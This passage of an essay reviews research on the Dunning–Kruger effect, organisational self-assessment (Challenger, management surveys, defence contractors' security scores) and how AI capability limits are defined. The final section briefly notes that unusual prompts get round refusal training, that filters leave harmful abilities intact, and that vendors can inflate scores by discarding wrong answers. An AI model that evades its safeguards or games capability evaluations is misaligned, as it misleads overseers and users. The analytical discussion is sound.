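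Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. People with extreme scores on one measure tend to be less extreme on any other measure that is imperfectly related to it. The problem arises here because researchers use the same score twice, first to sort the students and then to measure their error. Bad luck puts a student in the bottom group and also widens the gap between her estimate and her score. Researchers can avoid this by sorting students on one test and comparing estimates with scores on another. In the example, the bottom quarter from the first test would average 10 on the second and would no longer look overconfident.

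Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection about regression to the mean. They replied that regression alone should make the top and bottom quarters err by similar amounts, whereas their bottom quarter misjudged itself by nearly four times as much as the top quarter. This is a good reply to an explanation based only on regression, but in 2002 the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller combined regression with most people's well-known tendency to think they are better than average.

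### When everyone uses the same rule

Suppose that all students, good and bad, estimate their standing by the same rule:

$$\text{estimate} = 60 + 0.2 \times (\text{true percentile} - 50)$$

The 60 represents optimism, since a student who is exactly average puts herself at the 60th percentile. The 0.2 represents weak self-knowledge, since a student whose true rank is ten percentile points above another's gives an estimate only two points higher.

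| Quarter | True percentile (mean) | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 52.5 | +40 |
| Second | 37.5 | 57.5 | +20 |
| Third | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Top | 87.5 | 67.5 | −20 |

The famous pattern appears, with the bottom quarter far too confident and the top quarter slightly too modest, even though everyone in the example has equal insight. The third quarter is exactly right only because the rule happens to give the correct answer there.

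Subtracting the true percentile from the estimate shows where the lopsidedness comes from:

$$\text{error} = 10 - 0.8 \times (\text{true percentile} - 50)$$

Weak self-knowledge pulls everyone's estimate towards the middle, which puts the bottom quarter's estimates 30 places too high and the top quarter's 30 places too low. Shared optimism then raises both groups' estimates by 10 places, so the bottom quarter ends up 40 places too high and the top quarter 20 places too low. Researchers call this explanation *noise plus bias*. The noise is people's uncertainty about how good they are, and the bias is the direction they lean when uncertain.

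Real people scatter widely around any such rule, but a slope of 0.2 is realistic. In a 2014 synthesis of 22 earlier reviews, Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan found that the correlation between self-rated and measured ability averaged about 0.3. Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, cite a very similar figure for intelligence, 0.33 across 41 studies. To compare the slope with these correlations, one multiplies it by the spread of the true percentiles and divides by the spread of the estimates. True percentiles have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 29. In one large study of grammar, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 21. The rule would therefore produce a correlation of

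$$0.2 \times \frac{29}{21} \approx 0.28$$

The Cornell logic students, strong and weak alike, seem to have known even less about where they stood. On average, the bottom quarter put their test scores at the 62nd percentile and the top quarter put theirs at the 68th. These estimates were six percentile points apart, while the groups' actual scores were 74 points apart.

The ends of the scale add a further distortion. A student who deserves 97 marks out of 100 can overrate herself by at most three, but she can underrate herself by far more. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) modelled the exam predictions of 665 students in Moscow, assuming that everyone made random errors of the same typical size and that the ends of the scale limited some of them. The model reproduced the pattern, and they concluded that the pattern needs no psychological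 explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because the best-fitting version required errors with a spread of about 30 marks, while the students' actual errors had a spread of about 13.

People don't always overestimate how well they will do. The Moscow students predicted marks slightly below the ones they got, by 1.2 on average. They made their predictions just after finishing half the exam, and they could earn a bonus mark by coming within three marks of their actual mark.

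### Measuring awareness directly

Noise and bias could produce the pattern even if weak performers were no worse than strong ones at judging their own ability, but they may still be worse at it. A single estimate from each person can't settle the question, because it may be accurate by luck. Researchers need to know whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Skill and self-knowledge*, a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the methods before the researchers collected the data. This made it hard to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They used data from 151 students and graduates, who solved visual puzzles by choosing which of two shapes completed a grid. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. On another 90, participants also rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 4. Sorting people by the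 first set and measuring their errors on the second removed the effect of lucky and unlucky scores.

The researchers used the confidence ratings to measure awareness in two ways. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well someone's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. *Metacognitive efficiency* is how good that separation is, given how much she understood. For example, someone looking at a blurred photograph will often misidentify what it shows, and she will also have trouble telling when she has identified it correctly. Her sensitivity is low because she has little information, but her efficiency is perfect if her confidence reflects all of it.

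The calculation starts with how well a person does the task itself. Suppose the correct shape is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Let $H$ be the proportion of times she picks the left shape when it is correct, and $F$ the proportion of times she picks it when it is wrong. Her ability to tell them apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, $d'$ is about 1 − (−1), or 2. The researchers then work out what $d'$ would produce her pattern of confidence ratings if she were using all the information she had. This second figure, called meta-$d'$, is her sensitivity. If it comes to 1.5, her efficiency is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75.

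The strong form of the dual-burden account implies that poor performers are worse at the act of judging themselves, so their efficiency should be lower. McIntosh and colleagues found no sign of this. Sensitivity rose with performance (a correlation of 0.66), but the correlation between efficiency and performance was −0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Weak performers knew less, but they used what they knew about as well as anyone else.

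They were also less confident. The poorest performers gave an average rating of about 2.3 out of 4, roughly what the best performers gave to the answers they got wrong. The poorest performers barely beat guessing, yet their average was not closer to 1, which meant "very uncertain". McIntosh and colleagues point out that even the best performers did not go that low on puzzles they got wrong, so people may simply use the middle of the scale to express doubt.

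The Dunning–Kruger pattern still appeared when participants ranked themselves against other students. They placed themselves at the 58th percentile on average, and the weakest overrated themselves the most. But when the same people estimated their scores, the best performers underrated themselves by more than the worst overrated themselves. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), the average score was 77.5 and the average estimate was 62.4. Noise plus bias predicts this reversal, since a pessimistic bias enlarges the best performers' errors, but the reversal is harder to explain if incompetence causes the errors.

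McIntosh and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the link between low skill and overrating one's rank. Differences in performance accounted for all of it, and differences in awareness worked weakly in the opposite direction. Performance was bound to matter a great deal, because a person's error is her estimate minus her performance. But the dual-burden account also requires poor awareness to contribute to the link, and it did not. They concluded that their data refute the account, which seems fair for puzzles of this kind. Unlike the card puzzles, however, a grid of shapes gives people little opportunity to apply a mistaken theory with confidence.

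### Evidence from larger samples

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, repeated the Cornell logic and grammar studies online, with about 3,500 people in each. In their model, a person starts with some belief about her ability and revises it according to how well she thinks she is answering. She can be wrong about that. If $p$ is her chance of getting a question right and $\epsilon$ is her chance of misjudging whether she did, the chance that she believes her answer is right is

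$$(1-\epsilon) \times p + \epsilon \times (1-p)$$

The first part covers right answers that she recognises as right, and the second covers wrong answers that she thinks are right. Suppose everyone has a 40% chance of misjudging each answer ($\epsilon = 0.4$). Someone who gets 80% of the questions right will think she got 56% right, while someone who gets 30% right will think she got 46%. Their scores differ by 50 points, but their estimates differ by only 10. The weaker person overrates herself and the stronger one underrates herself, even though they misjudge their answers equally often.

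Jansen and colleagues compared this version of the model with one in which weak performers misjudge their answers more often, and the second fitted better. In logic, the best estimate of $\epsilon$, the chance of misjudging an answer, fell from 0.5 for people with the lowest scores, no better than tossing a coin, to 0.35 for people with perfect scores. In grammar it fell from 0.45 to 0.35. With so many participants, the statistical support for a difference is strong, but the difference is modest, and allowing for it reduced the model's squared errors by about 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logic. When the researchers grouped people into quarters, as most earlier studies had, the two versions looked almost identical.

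This result is often cited in support of the dual-burden account, but it agrees with much of what McIntosh and colleagues found. Both teams concluded that weak performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Jansen and colleagues found that this weakness adds a little to the overrating, while McIntosh and colleagues found that it does not. Jansen and colleagues inferred the weakness from people's estimates of their total scores, so they couldn't tell whether weak performers judge badly or merely have less information to judge with.

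Most studies in this field use university students, who have already passed through a selection process. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, instead used a long-running study of people born in Britain in a single week of 1970. They combined 18 tests that 4,429 of these people had taken at the ages of 5, 10 and 16, so luck on any one day mattered little. They compared the scores with the children's answers to questions such as whether they thought they were clever. A curve fitted the relationship better than the straight line that would be expected if everyone followed a rule like the one above. Self-ratings followed measured ability more closely among more able children.

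So a single rule for everybody is probably too simple. Adamecz and colleagues found that less able children's self-ratings were less informative about their ability. But the researchers put both measures on scales with an average of zero, which removes any optimism the children shared, so the finding does not show that less able children overrated themselves by any absolute standard.

Hofer and colleagues looked for a similar curve by testing the verbal, numerical and spatial intelligence of 281 people, most of them university students. The traditional method, which compares quarters of the group, suggested a Dunning–Kruger effect in verbal, spatial and general intelligence. When they used methods designed to exclude regression and shared optimism, they found some support for the effect only in verbal intelligence. A slight curve would be hard to detect in such a small, well-educated group,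 so this doesn't directly contradict the British results, but it suggests that any effect is small or limited to certain abilities.

Some apparent overconfidence may come from people who weren't trying. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice test will score about 25%. If they also choose their self-rating at random, it will average 50%, so they will look overconfident by 25 points without having judged their ability. Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026), in *Unskilled but Aware of It*, compared 11,229 real results on a science literacy test with the same number of simulated random responses. They concluded that at least 90% of participants had made a sincere effort, and that these people were about as likely to underrate themselves as to overrate themselves. They also concluded that random guessers could account for nearly all the gross overrating.

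Someone who clicks at random out of boredom may give the same answers as someone who doesn't know the material, so the simulation can't show which kind of person a particular low scorer was. The test also had low stakes, which invites careless answers. Still, the average estimates that researchers plot for the bottom quarter probably include some bored people along with the incompetent ones.

### Dunning's defence

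Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, accuses critics of concentrating on a small part of the evidence. He points to a study by Jan Feld and colleagues, who sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses and then compared their exam predictions with their results. Because the sorting used earlier grades, luck in the exam could not produce the Dunning-Kruger effect, which was smaller but still present. Dunning adds that the effect also remained when he and others corrected for unreliable test scores.

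These are good replies to the objection about luck, but they don't rule out the noise-plus-bias explanation. In that explanation, the pattern comes from people's uncertain estimates of their own ability, so it would appear even if every test measured ability perfectly. McIntosh and colleagues also used separate tests and found the pattern, but explained it without the dual burden.

Some of Dunning's other examples don't use percentiles. Of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 36 failed the assessment, and only three of those 36 realised it. After watching a video of their own performance, 17 did. This is incomplete evidence for the dual burden, because all the students may have automatically assumed they would pass, in which case only those who failed would have been wrong. The video taught no new technique, yet it helped 14 more students recognise that they had failed,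 which shows that people can learn about their mistakes from better evidence as well as from greater skill.

Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Unskilled and unaware*, asked 653 students in the United Arab Emirates to estimate their quiz scores and rate their confidence in those estimates. The bottom quarter averaged 47 out of 100 and estimated 71, while the top quarter averaged 89 and estimated 86. Weak students were less confident in their estimates, at 3.2 on a five-point scale compared with 3.9 for strong students. Within the bottom quarter, however, the most confident students tended to make the least accurate estimates, while in the top quarter the most confident tended to be the most accurate.

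Coutinho and colleagues take this as support for the dual-burden account, but a simpler explanation is that more confident students gave higher estimates, as they also found in all four quarters. A higher estimate is usually less accurate in the bottom quarter, where nearly everyone guesses too high, and more accurate in the top quarter, where students tend to guess slightly low. Confidence would therefore go with error at the bottom and with accuracy at the top, whether or not the two groups differed in insight.

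Dunning's strongest argument is that people who use a wrong method are less likely to realize they don't know the answer than people who have no method. He and his colleagues asked how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded every year. The answer is £265. Many people say £200, because they add £5 for each year and forget that the interest earns interest. They tend to be quite sure of this answer because they have a method and applied it correctly. In a talk published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), Dunning gave a similar example from geography. Americans were about 80% sure that they knew in which season the Earth is closest to the sun, but most chose summer and only 15% gave the correct answer, winter.

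McIntosh and colleagues accept that a mistaken rule can make people confidently wrong, but they consider these special cases, while Dunning thinks they are common. Neither side has shown how often they occur outside the laboratory, where nobody chooses the questions to trick people.

Other results in the talk suggest that learning does not always make people more self-aware. Dunning's team asked students about legal concepts in psychology that the researchers had invented. By the end of a course on psychology and law, 83% claimed some knowledge of them, far more than in a comparison class. The course presumably taught the students a good deal, but it also made them worse at recognising the limits of their knowledge.

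In another study, the researchers told business students how they had scored on a test of emotional intelligence, then offered them a half-price book on improving it. Of the top quarter, 64% wanted the book, compared with 20% of the bottom quarter. Dunning attributes this difference to ego. The weakest students had just received their low scores, so a lack of information doesn't explain why most of them turned down the book.

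### Knowing that one errs and knowing where

Much of the disagreement disappears if knowing how often you make mistakes is separated from knowing which of your results are wrong. Suppose an expert clerk and a novice each check 100 foreign certificates. The expert misreads two, both among the five she marked as doubtful. The novice misreads 30. She may admit that she makes many mistakes, but she feels almost as unsure about the certificates she read correctly as about those she misread. If her supervisor rechecks only the ones she doubted, many of the errors will remain.

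The novice knows enough to ask for a general safeguard, such as having someone recheck all her work, but not enough to say where a specific one should go. This part of the second premise has good support. McIntosh and colleagues, Jansen and colleagues, and the original Cornell studies all found that people who do a task badly are worse at spotting their own errors, whatever the reason.

Some weak performers are grossly overconfident, particularly when they hold a mistaken theory, but research has not established that weak performers are in general. In Germany, for example, 1 is the best school mark and 6 the worst. A clerk who assumes that higher marks are better will confidently reject the strongest German applicants, and a supervisor who asks whether she feels unsure about any of them will not discover the mistake. But she may otherwise be an excellent clerk. Experts also hold mistaken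 theories, and may apply them more often.

Under the noise-plus-bias account, people at every level of skill are unsure of their standing, and most lean towards optimism. This weakens one reason for expecting AI developers to misjudge their systems, because showing that they are incompetent wouldn't be enough to show that they are overconfident. But competent developers may also misjudge their systems. Magnus and Peresetsky mention a survey in which 42% of engineers placed their own work in the top 5% among their peers.

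## How accurately organisations judge their own competence

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard that the engineers had objected. A seal failed, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

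It is hard to say whether NASA knew about the danger, because engineers at its contractor and some of its own middle managers knew, but the people who made the final decision did not. Organisations can forget or ignore what they know, as individuals can, but they can also fail to pass it on. Since the argument is about missing safeguards, the useful test of *organisational awareness* is whether somebody with the authority to protect against a weakness knows about it. By that test, an organisation can be unaware of a weakness that its employees regularly discuss.

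Organisations lose knowledge of their own faults for ordinary reasons. An employee who finds a fault may not realise that a manager is about to make a decision that depends on it, or may prefer to keep quiet. For example, bosses may blame IT staff for the security gaps that the staff report. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits cybersecurity assessors for the US military, calls this an "inherent conflict of interest". When failures are rare, a bad estimate of competence can also go uncontradicted for years.

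Organisations also have records, tests and outside reviewers, which the students in the Cornell experiments lacked. But somebody has to decide to use them, and managers who think nothing is wrong have little reason to pay for an inspection.

### How managers rate their own firms

Over 15 years, economists including Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen measured how well 12,000 firms in 34 countries were run, according to VoxDev's *World Management Survey*. *Management Practice and Productivity* (Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues, 2010) describes the method. Interviewers asked plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers about 18 topics, such as how the firm ran its shop floor and dealt with talented staff, and scored the firm from 1 to 5 on each. The managers did not know how the scoring worked, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firm's performance.

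The scores seem to reflect real differences between firms. When the researchers had different interviewers question different managers at other plants of the same firm, the two sets of scores agreed well. Firms with higher scores also tended to be more productive and profitable, and to grow faster.

In one study, managers ended an interview by rating how well managed their firm was, excluding themselves, on a scale from 1 to 10. These ratings were unrelated to the firm's productivity. The researchers concluded that managers don't know how well their own firms are run, what good management consists of, or both.

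This resembles the rule each student used to estimate her rank in the earlier example, except that here the slope is about zero. The worst firms can therefore be the most overrated even if their managers have no less insight than other managers. The survey supports the practical worry that badly run firms don't know they are badly run. It gives no particular support to the dual-burden account, because managers of good firms seem equally unable to judge how well their firms are run.

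Incentives probably explain little of this, since the managers gained nothing from a high rating and weren't grading themselves. Poor measurement may explain some of it. A firm's productivity depends on its machinery as well as its management, and a manager whose local competitors are all badly run may be right to think her firm is better than average. IESE (2016), a business school, notes that comparing an organisation with its own past is fairly easy, while comparing it with other organisations is complex and prone to bias.

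Organisations can misjudge their own performance even when figures on it are available. For *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (2010), Jha and Epstein surveyed the chairs of more than 700 US hospital boards, and fewer than half put quality of care among their top two priorities. HealthLeaders Media reported that 66% of chairs at low-performing hospitals said their boards had moderate or substantial expertise in quality, compared with 87% at high-performing ones. Jha and colleagues later surveyed board chairs in England, and 132 of 171 responded. These chairs greatly overestimated how well their hospitals did on quality measures they could have looked up, much as American chairs did.

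Firms judge themselves better on questions they have to answer repeatedly and whose answers they eventually learn. In *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (2025), Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues studied over 20,000 British firms using surveys from July 2017 and November 2020, when Brexit and then Covid made the future unusually uncertain. Better-managed firms forecast their own turnover and the national economy more accurately, and were more confident in their forecasts.

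Here the badly managed firms were less accurate, as the second premise predicts, but they were also less confident, so they had some idea of their own unreliability. That is enough for them to take a general precaution, such as keeping more cash in the bank. Feedback probably explains the difference from the management ratings, since every firm finds out what it sold last year but hardly any has its management assessed annually.

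### The odds of losing a Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the *Challenger* accident, titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it he compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the Shuttle and its crew. They ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman observed that a risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

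The Shuttle fleet flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011. Two of those flights ended in disaster, *Challenger*'s in 1986 and *Columbia*'s in 2003. If $p$ is the chance of losing any one flight, and flights are independent, the chance of at least two losses is

$$1 - (1-p)^{135} - 135 \times p \times (1-p)^{134}$$

The last two terms subtract the chance of no losses and the chance of exactly one. The table compares the result with the chance of 24 flights without a loss, which was the record before *Challenger*'s last flight.

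| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% | About 1 in 1.1 million |

Two of the space shuttle programme's 135 flights ended in the loss of the shuttle. This fits the engineers' estimate of about 1 in 100 and all but rules out the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The record doesn't confirm the engineers' exact figure, because two losses would also be unsurprising if the true risk per flight were 1 in 50 or 1 in 200. Richard Feynman reported these estimates after the Challenger accident, and hindsight may have made some engineers more pessimistic.

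NASA's first 24 successful flights could hardly have settled whether the risk per flight was 1% or, as managers estimated, 0.001%. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should have finished those flights only 56% sure that the managers were right. In practice, people find a run of successes much more persuasive than that, and NASA had no easy way to tell the two risks apart from experience.

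NASA had warnings before the Challenger accident, but officials misread them. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eaten into one of the O-rings. The damage was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, so officials concluded that the seal had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Similarly, an unexplained crack a third of the way through a beam does not show that the beam has strength to spare, because nobody knows what would stop the next crack from going deeper.

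Feynman left open why the managers' figure was so low. They may have wanted to reassure the government and protect NASA's funding. Or they may have believed the figure, which would imply "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. Both explanations may be true, since a figure first produced to impress politicians can end up in planning documents, where later managers take it for a finding.

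The engineers and managers worked on the same programme, and some of the managers were themselves engineers, so none of this shows that less able people judge worse. The two groups differed in how closely they worked with the hardware and in whom they answered to. This is more worrying for the argument about safeguards than simple incompetence would be, because an organisation full of skilled people could have the same problem.

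### Defence contractors mark their own security

US companies that handle sensitive but unclassified military information have to meet 110 security requirements, and each company scores itself. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on the requirement's importance, so the lowest possible score is −203. In the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a regulation that introduced more checks, officials acknowledged that they had relied on companies' own word and that government assessors had inspected only 357 organisations.

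In 2022, assessors compared 16 contractors' self-assessed scores with the official ones. The self-assessments averaged 56 points and the official scores averaged −58, according to Etactics' *Cyber AB September Town Hall* (2022), a summary of the assessors' presentation. From a starting score of 110, the contractors had deducted an average of 54 points, while the assessors deducted 168, about three times as many.

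Sixteen is a small sample, but weaknesses were common. README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push* reported that three quarters of the 220 contractors that government experts assessed lacked baseline protections.

Part of the gap arises because the assessors reviewed the 16 companies' security plans rather than inspecting their computers. A security plan is supposed to explain how the company meets every requirement, but companies often just restated the requirement. A company that wrote "We have strong passwords" would lose points even if its passwords were excellent. So some contractors were probably more secure than their scores suggest, though a company that can't describe its own protections may not know whether they work.

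Ignorance of the rules explains some of the rest. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* cites an industry survey in which about 45% of respondents had not read the standard. Etactics reports that many companies misunderstood it, thinking they needed multi-factor authentication (such as a password plus a code sent to a phone) only when connecting to an outside system. The rule covers any connection to a network. These companies might have known exactly how their staff logged in and still given themselves too many points.

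Incentives also mattered. In March 2022 the government announced that it would start reviewing security plans. Over the next four months, 156 contractors lowered their own scores by more than 100 points, one of them from a perfect 110 to −203 (Snodgrass 2022, *CMMC Update*, recounting the same presentation). These companies had learned nothing new about their networks from the announcement, but a wrong score was now more likely to get them into trouble. Presumably some had known that their scores were too high and others had never looked carefully, but both groups could have been more accurate all along. Snodgrass blames misunderstanding of the standard, which fits the 16 reviewed companies better than a sudden drop before any review had taken place. Some companies also raised their scores substantially during this period, so not all of them had been exaggerating.

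At least one company knew its security was weaker than its official score indicated. Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score* describes a contractor that kept a positive score on file with the government after an internal assessment had produced a score of −142. The company corrected the score three months after receiving a subpoena and later paid $4.6 million to settle the case. Because the internal assessment had identified and counted the company's weaknesses, the official score was a misleading measure of how well the company understood them.

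The averages do not show whether the least secure contractors misjudged themselves the most, though these contractors had the most room to overestimate their security, just as students with low marks have the most room to overestimate their performance. In the Cybersecurity Ventures assessments, contractors met 39% of the requirements on average and large companies met nearly 60%, but the large companies may or may not have judged their own security more accurately.

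Organisations do, however, show some sign of a dual burden. Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, list the ten requirements that companies most often failed. Seven are ways of finding weaknesses or noticing trouble, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, reviewing activity logs and testing the plan for responding to an attack. A company that doesn't scan its network is less secure and also less likely to find out. But it can buy a scanner within days, which is faster than a student can learn grammar.

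This probably explains only part of the problem. The two most common failures were in encryption and multi-factor authentication, and a company can check both with a checklist. By Etactics' figures, these two made up 12% of all failures, and the other eight in the top ten made up 17%. The remaining 71% were spread over a hundred other requirements.

### What outside checks change

The rush to correct scores in 2022 suggests that the prospect of an inspection makes organisations more honest, or at least more careful. An inspection can also find problems that a sincere self-assessment missed. The Cyber AB, which had to meet the same 110 requirements as the contractors, admits that "despite our best efforts" its self-assessments lacked the rigour of the practice assessment it then paid for and of the government's assessment after that. The Cyber AB accredits independent assessors, so it has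 an interest in saying that people need them. Still, if an organisation that specialises in this standard couldn't assess itself properly, a small maker of aircraft parts will probably struggle to do so.

By 2026 contractors had become less sure of themselves, even though they scored themselves higher. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) reports that the average self-reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in an annual survey commissioned by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the share of contractors with high confidence in their self-assessed readiness fell from 89% to 65% over the same period. It had been 94% in 2024. Companies facing an independent review may have learned enough about the standard to see how they could fail it, but the survey can't confirm this without official scores for the same companies. MeriTalk describes a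 different survey in which 96% of contractors were confident that their scores would survive a review, although only 60% had a current score on file.

Contractors that have faced an independent assessment seem to do fairly well. MeriTalk reported that 63% of them said in the CyberSheath survey they had passed at the first attempt, compared with the quarter that met the standard in the government's earlier inspections. But 97% had used outside help to prepare, and companies that volunteer early are likely to be the better ones, so the effect of the assessment can't be separated from these other factors.

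A company can also pass an assessment without knowing its own weaknesses. The Cyber AB complains that it had to carry out exercises "solely to satisfy assessment expectations" and word its documents in a particular way, which took a lot of work and did little for its security. A company can get better at predicting what an assessor will say without learning much about what an attacker could do. Its knowledge also goes out of date, because each new cloud service or piece of software can give attackers a way in that didn't exist on the day of the assessment.

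Even a disaster followed by a public inquiry may not change an organisation for long. Seventeen years after *Challenger*, a piece of foam hit *Columbia*'s wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage while the Shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request, and *Columbia* broke up on its way home. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, just as O-rings had eroded without failing before *Challenger*.

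Feynman found one part of the Shuttle programme that judged its own work well. The group that wrote the flight software handed it to a separate team, which looked for faults as a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error at that stage as serious. This checking was a permanent part of the job, so it didn't depend on anyone first suspecting a problem. Yet some managers had suggested cutting back the tests as expensive and no longer necessary so late in the programme, an easy mistake to make when tests keep finding few errors.

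Cost is a real objection to assessments, particularly for small companies. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) gives official estimates of $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment, depending on the type. GAO, the US government's audit office, also warns that there may be too few private assessors to meet demand. Without checks, however, known rules can go unenforced for years. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) concluded that security failings at contractors existed because contracting officials had not verified compliance.

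The Pentagon had planned to require independent assessments more widely from 10 November 2026. In July it suspended the plan because of the cost to companies, and Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* notes that this left self-reporting as the programme's only requirement.

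## What a capability limit is and why it is hard to find

The developer of a general-purpose AI model has no complete list of tasks to check it against, because nobody can write down everything that users will ask it to do. A defence contractor, by contrast, can find gaps in its security by checking it against a list of 110 requirements. Anyone looking for the model's limits also has to decide first what it means to say that the model can or can't do something.

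### What it means for a model to be able to do something

One correct answer is weak evidence that a chatbot can add. If asked for the sum of 23 and 34, a chatbot would answer 57 even if it were only following a user's earlier instruction to reply "57" to everything, and a program that produces random numbers will sometimes produce 57 too. A wrong answer is equally weak evidence that the chatbot can't add, since an odd phrasing may have caused the mistake.

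In 2024 the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed a definition that deals with both problems. Testers first define the task and what counts as success, such as giving the correct sum of any two two-digit numbers. They also describe the background conditions, including the prompt's wording, the model's settings and any tools it can use. Under their definition, a model can do the task if, in at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries".

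Harding and Sharadin say that a model tries to add when adding is the best explanation of its output, a definition that doesn't assume models have intentions. Testers can check this by changing the question. If they replace 23 with 24, the answer should change, and if they write "plus" instead of the symbol, it should stay the same. A chatbot told to reply "57" fails the first check. A model that passes both checks may still get sums wrong, in which case it is trying to add and failing.

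The same method can expose shortcuts. If most of the fracture images in its training data came from one portable scanner, software for reading X-rays might learn to report a fracture whenever it detects that scanner's marks. It could score very well on images from the same hospital, but if testers add the marks to images of healthy bones, it will wrongly report fractures.

On this account, a model's capability differs from its performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A pianist doesn't lose her ability when the piano is out of tune. Similarly, asking a model to work step by step can raise its score without altering the model. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries to fulfill them, so the ability remains and an unusual prompt can bring it out.

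Engineers tend to prefer definitions they can calculate. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average score over many similar questions and prompts stays above a threshold, even when the wording changes slightly. It calls a capability "latent" if prompting or similar methods can bring it out, and "absent" if the model would need further training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the chance of success. A model essentially never succeeds below the lower threshold, succeeds reliably above the higher one, and succeeds sometimes in between.

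The same model can have a capability under one of these definitions and lack it under another. Suppose a model translates 99% of contracts accurately with a carefully written prompt, but only 80% with the prompts that a law firm's staff type. If 95% counts as reliable, the model can translate contracts under Harding and Sharadin's definition, but not under one that averages over the staff's prompts. The firm needs the 80% figure, but for a dangerous task the best prompt matters more, because a determined person will look for it. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by distinguishing a model's general ability from its ability in one particular deployment.

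What counts as "reliably" also depends on the task. A 5% failure rate is tolerable for film recommendations but not for drug doses, and a 5% success rate at breaking into banks would be alarming. Whatever the threshold, one failure doesn't establish a limit. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible causes, including ambiguous wording, random variation in the output and a fault in the program that reads the answers. It looks instead for poor results across a "slice" of similar test questions, such as all those involving foreign certificates.

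### Objections from the philosophy of ability

Harding and Sharadin adapted the old idea that a person is able to do whatever she would do if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes several counterexamples, most of which have a parallel in AI.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man who can't bring himself to touch red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he is unable to take one because he can't make that choice. A model would be in the same position if its training were so thorough that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin concede that their definition might wrongly count this model as able to produce hate speech. One amendment is to require that some action leading to the result is "practically available", which for a language model could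 mean that it has a reasonable chance of producing the relevant text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the philosophers who proposed this don't explain what makes an action available to a person. The difficulty is mostly theoretical for now, since people keep finding prompts that get round such training.

A second counterexample is a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, but presumably she had the ability. Requiring reliable success solves this, because a golfer who sinks 19 out of 20 such putts can clearly sink them. The philosopher Romy Jaster similarly proposes that an ability requires success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations. Deciding which situations are relevant is fairly easy for a putt, but for a model that millions of people use in their own ways, it is most of the difficulty in judging what the model can do.

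A crystal glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if someone struck it. In the same way, a model behind a filter that blocks every harmful answer still has its harmful abilities. This matters because the developer's own staff may use the model without the filter, and a thief who copied the model wouldn't copy the filter.

A more practical worry is that the definition lets testers discard answers when the model wasn't trying. If a model gets 60 sums out of 100 right and the vendor dismisses 35 of the wrong answers as non-attempts, the score rises from 60% to 92% (60 out of 65). Harding and Sharadin guard against this by having testers decide in advance how to check whether the model is trying, and they distrust results from a model that tries on only a few questions. Discarding wrong answers doesn't help a deployer, since customers receive them whether or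 not the model was trying.

### Limits that designers can draw in advance

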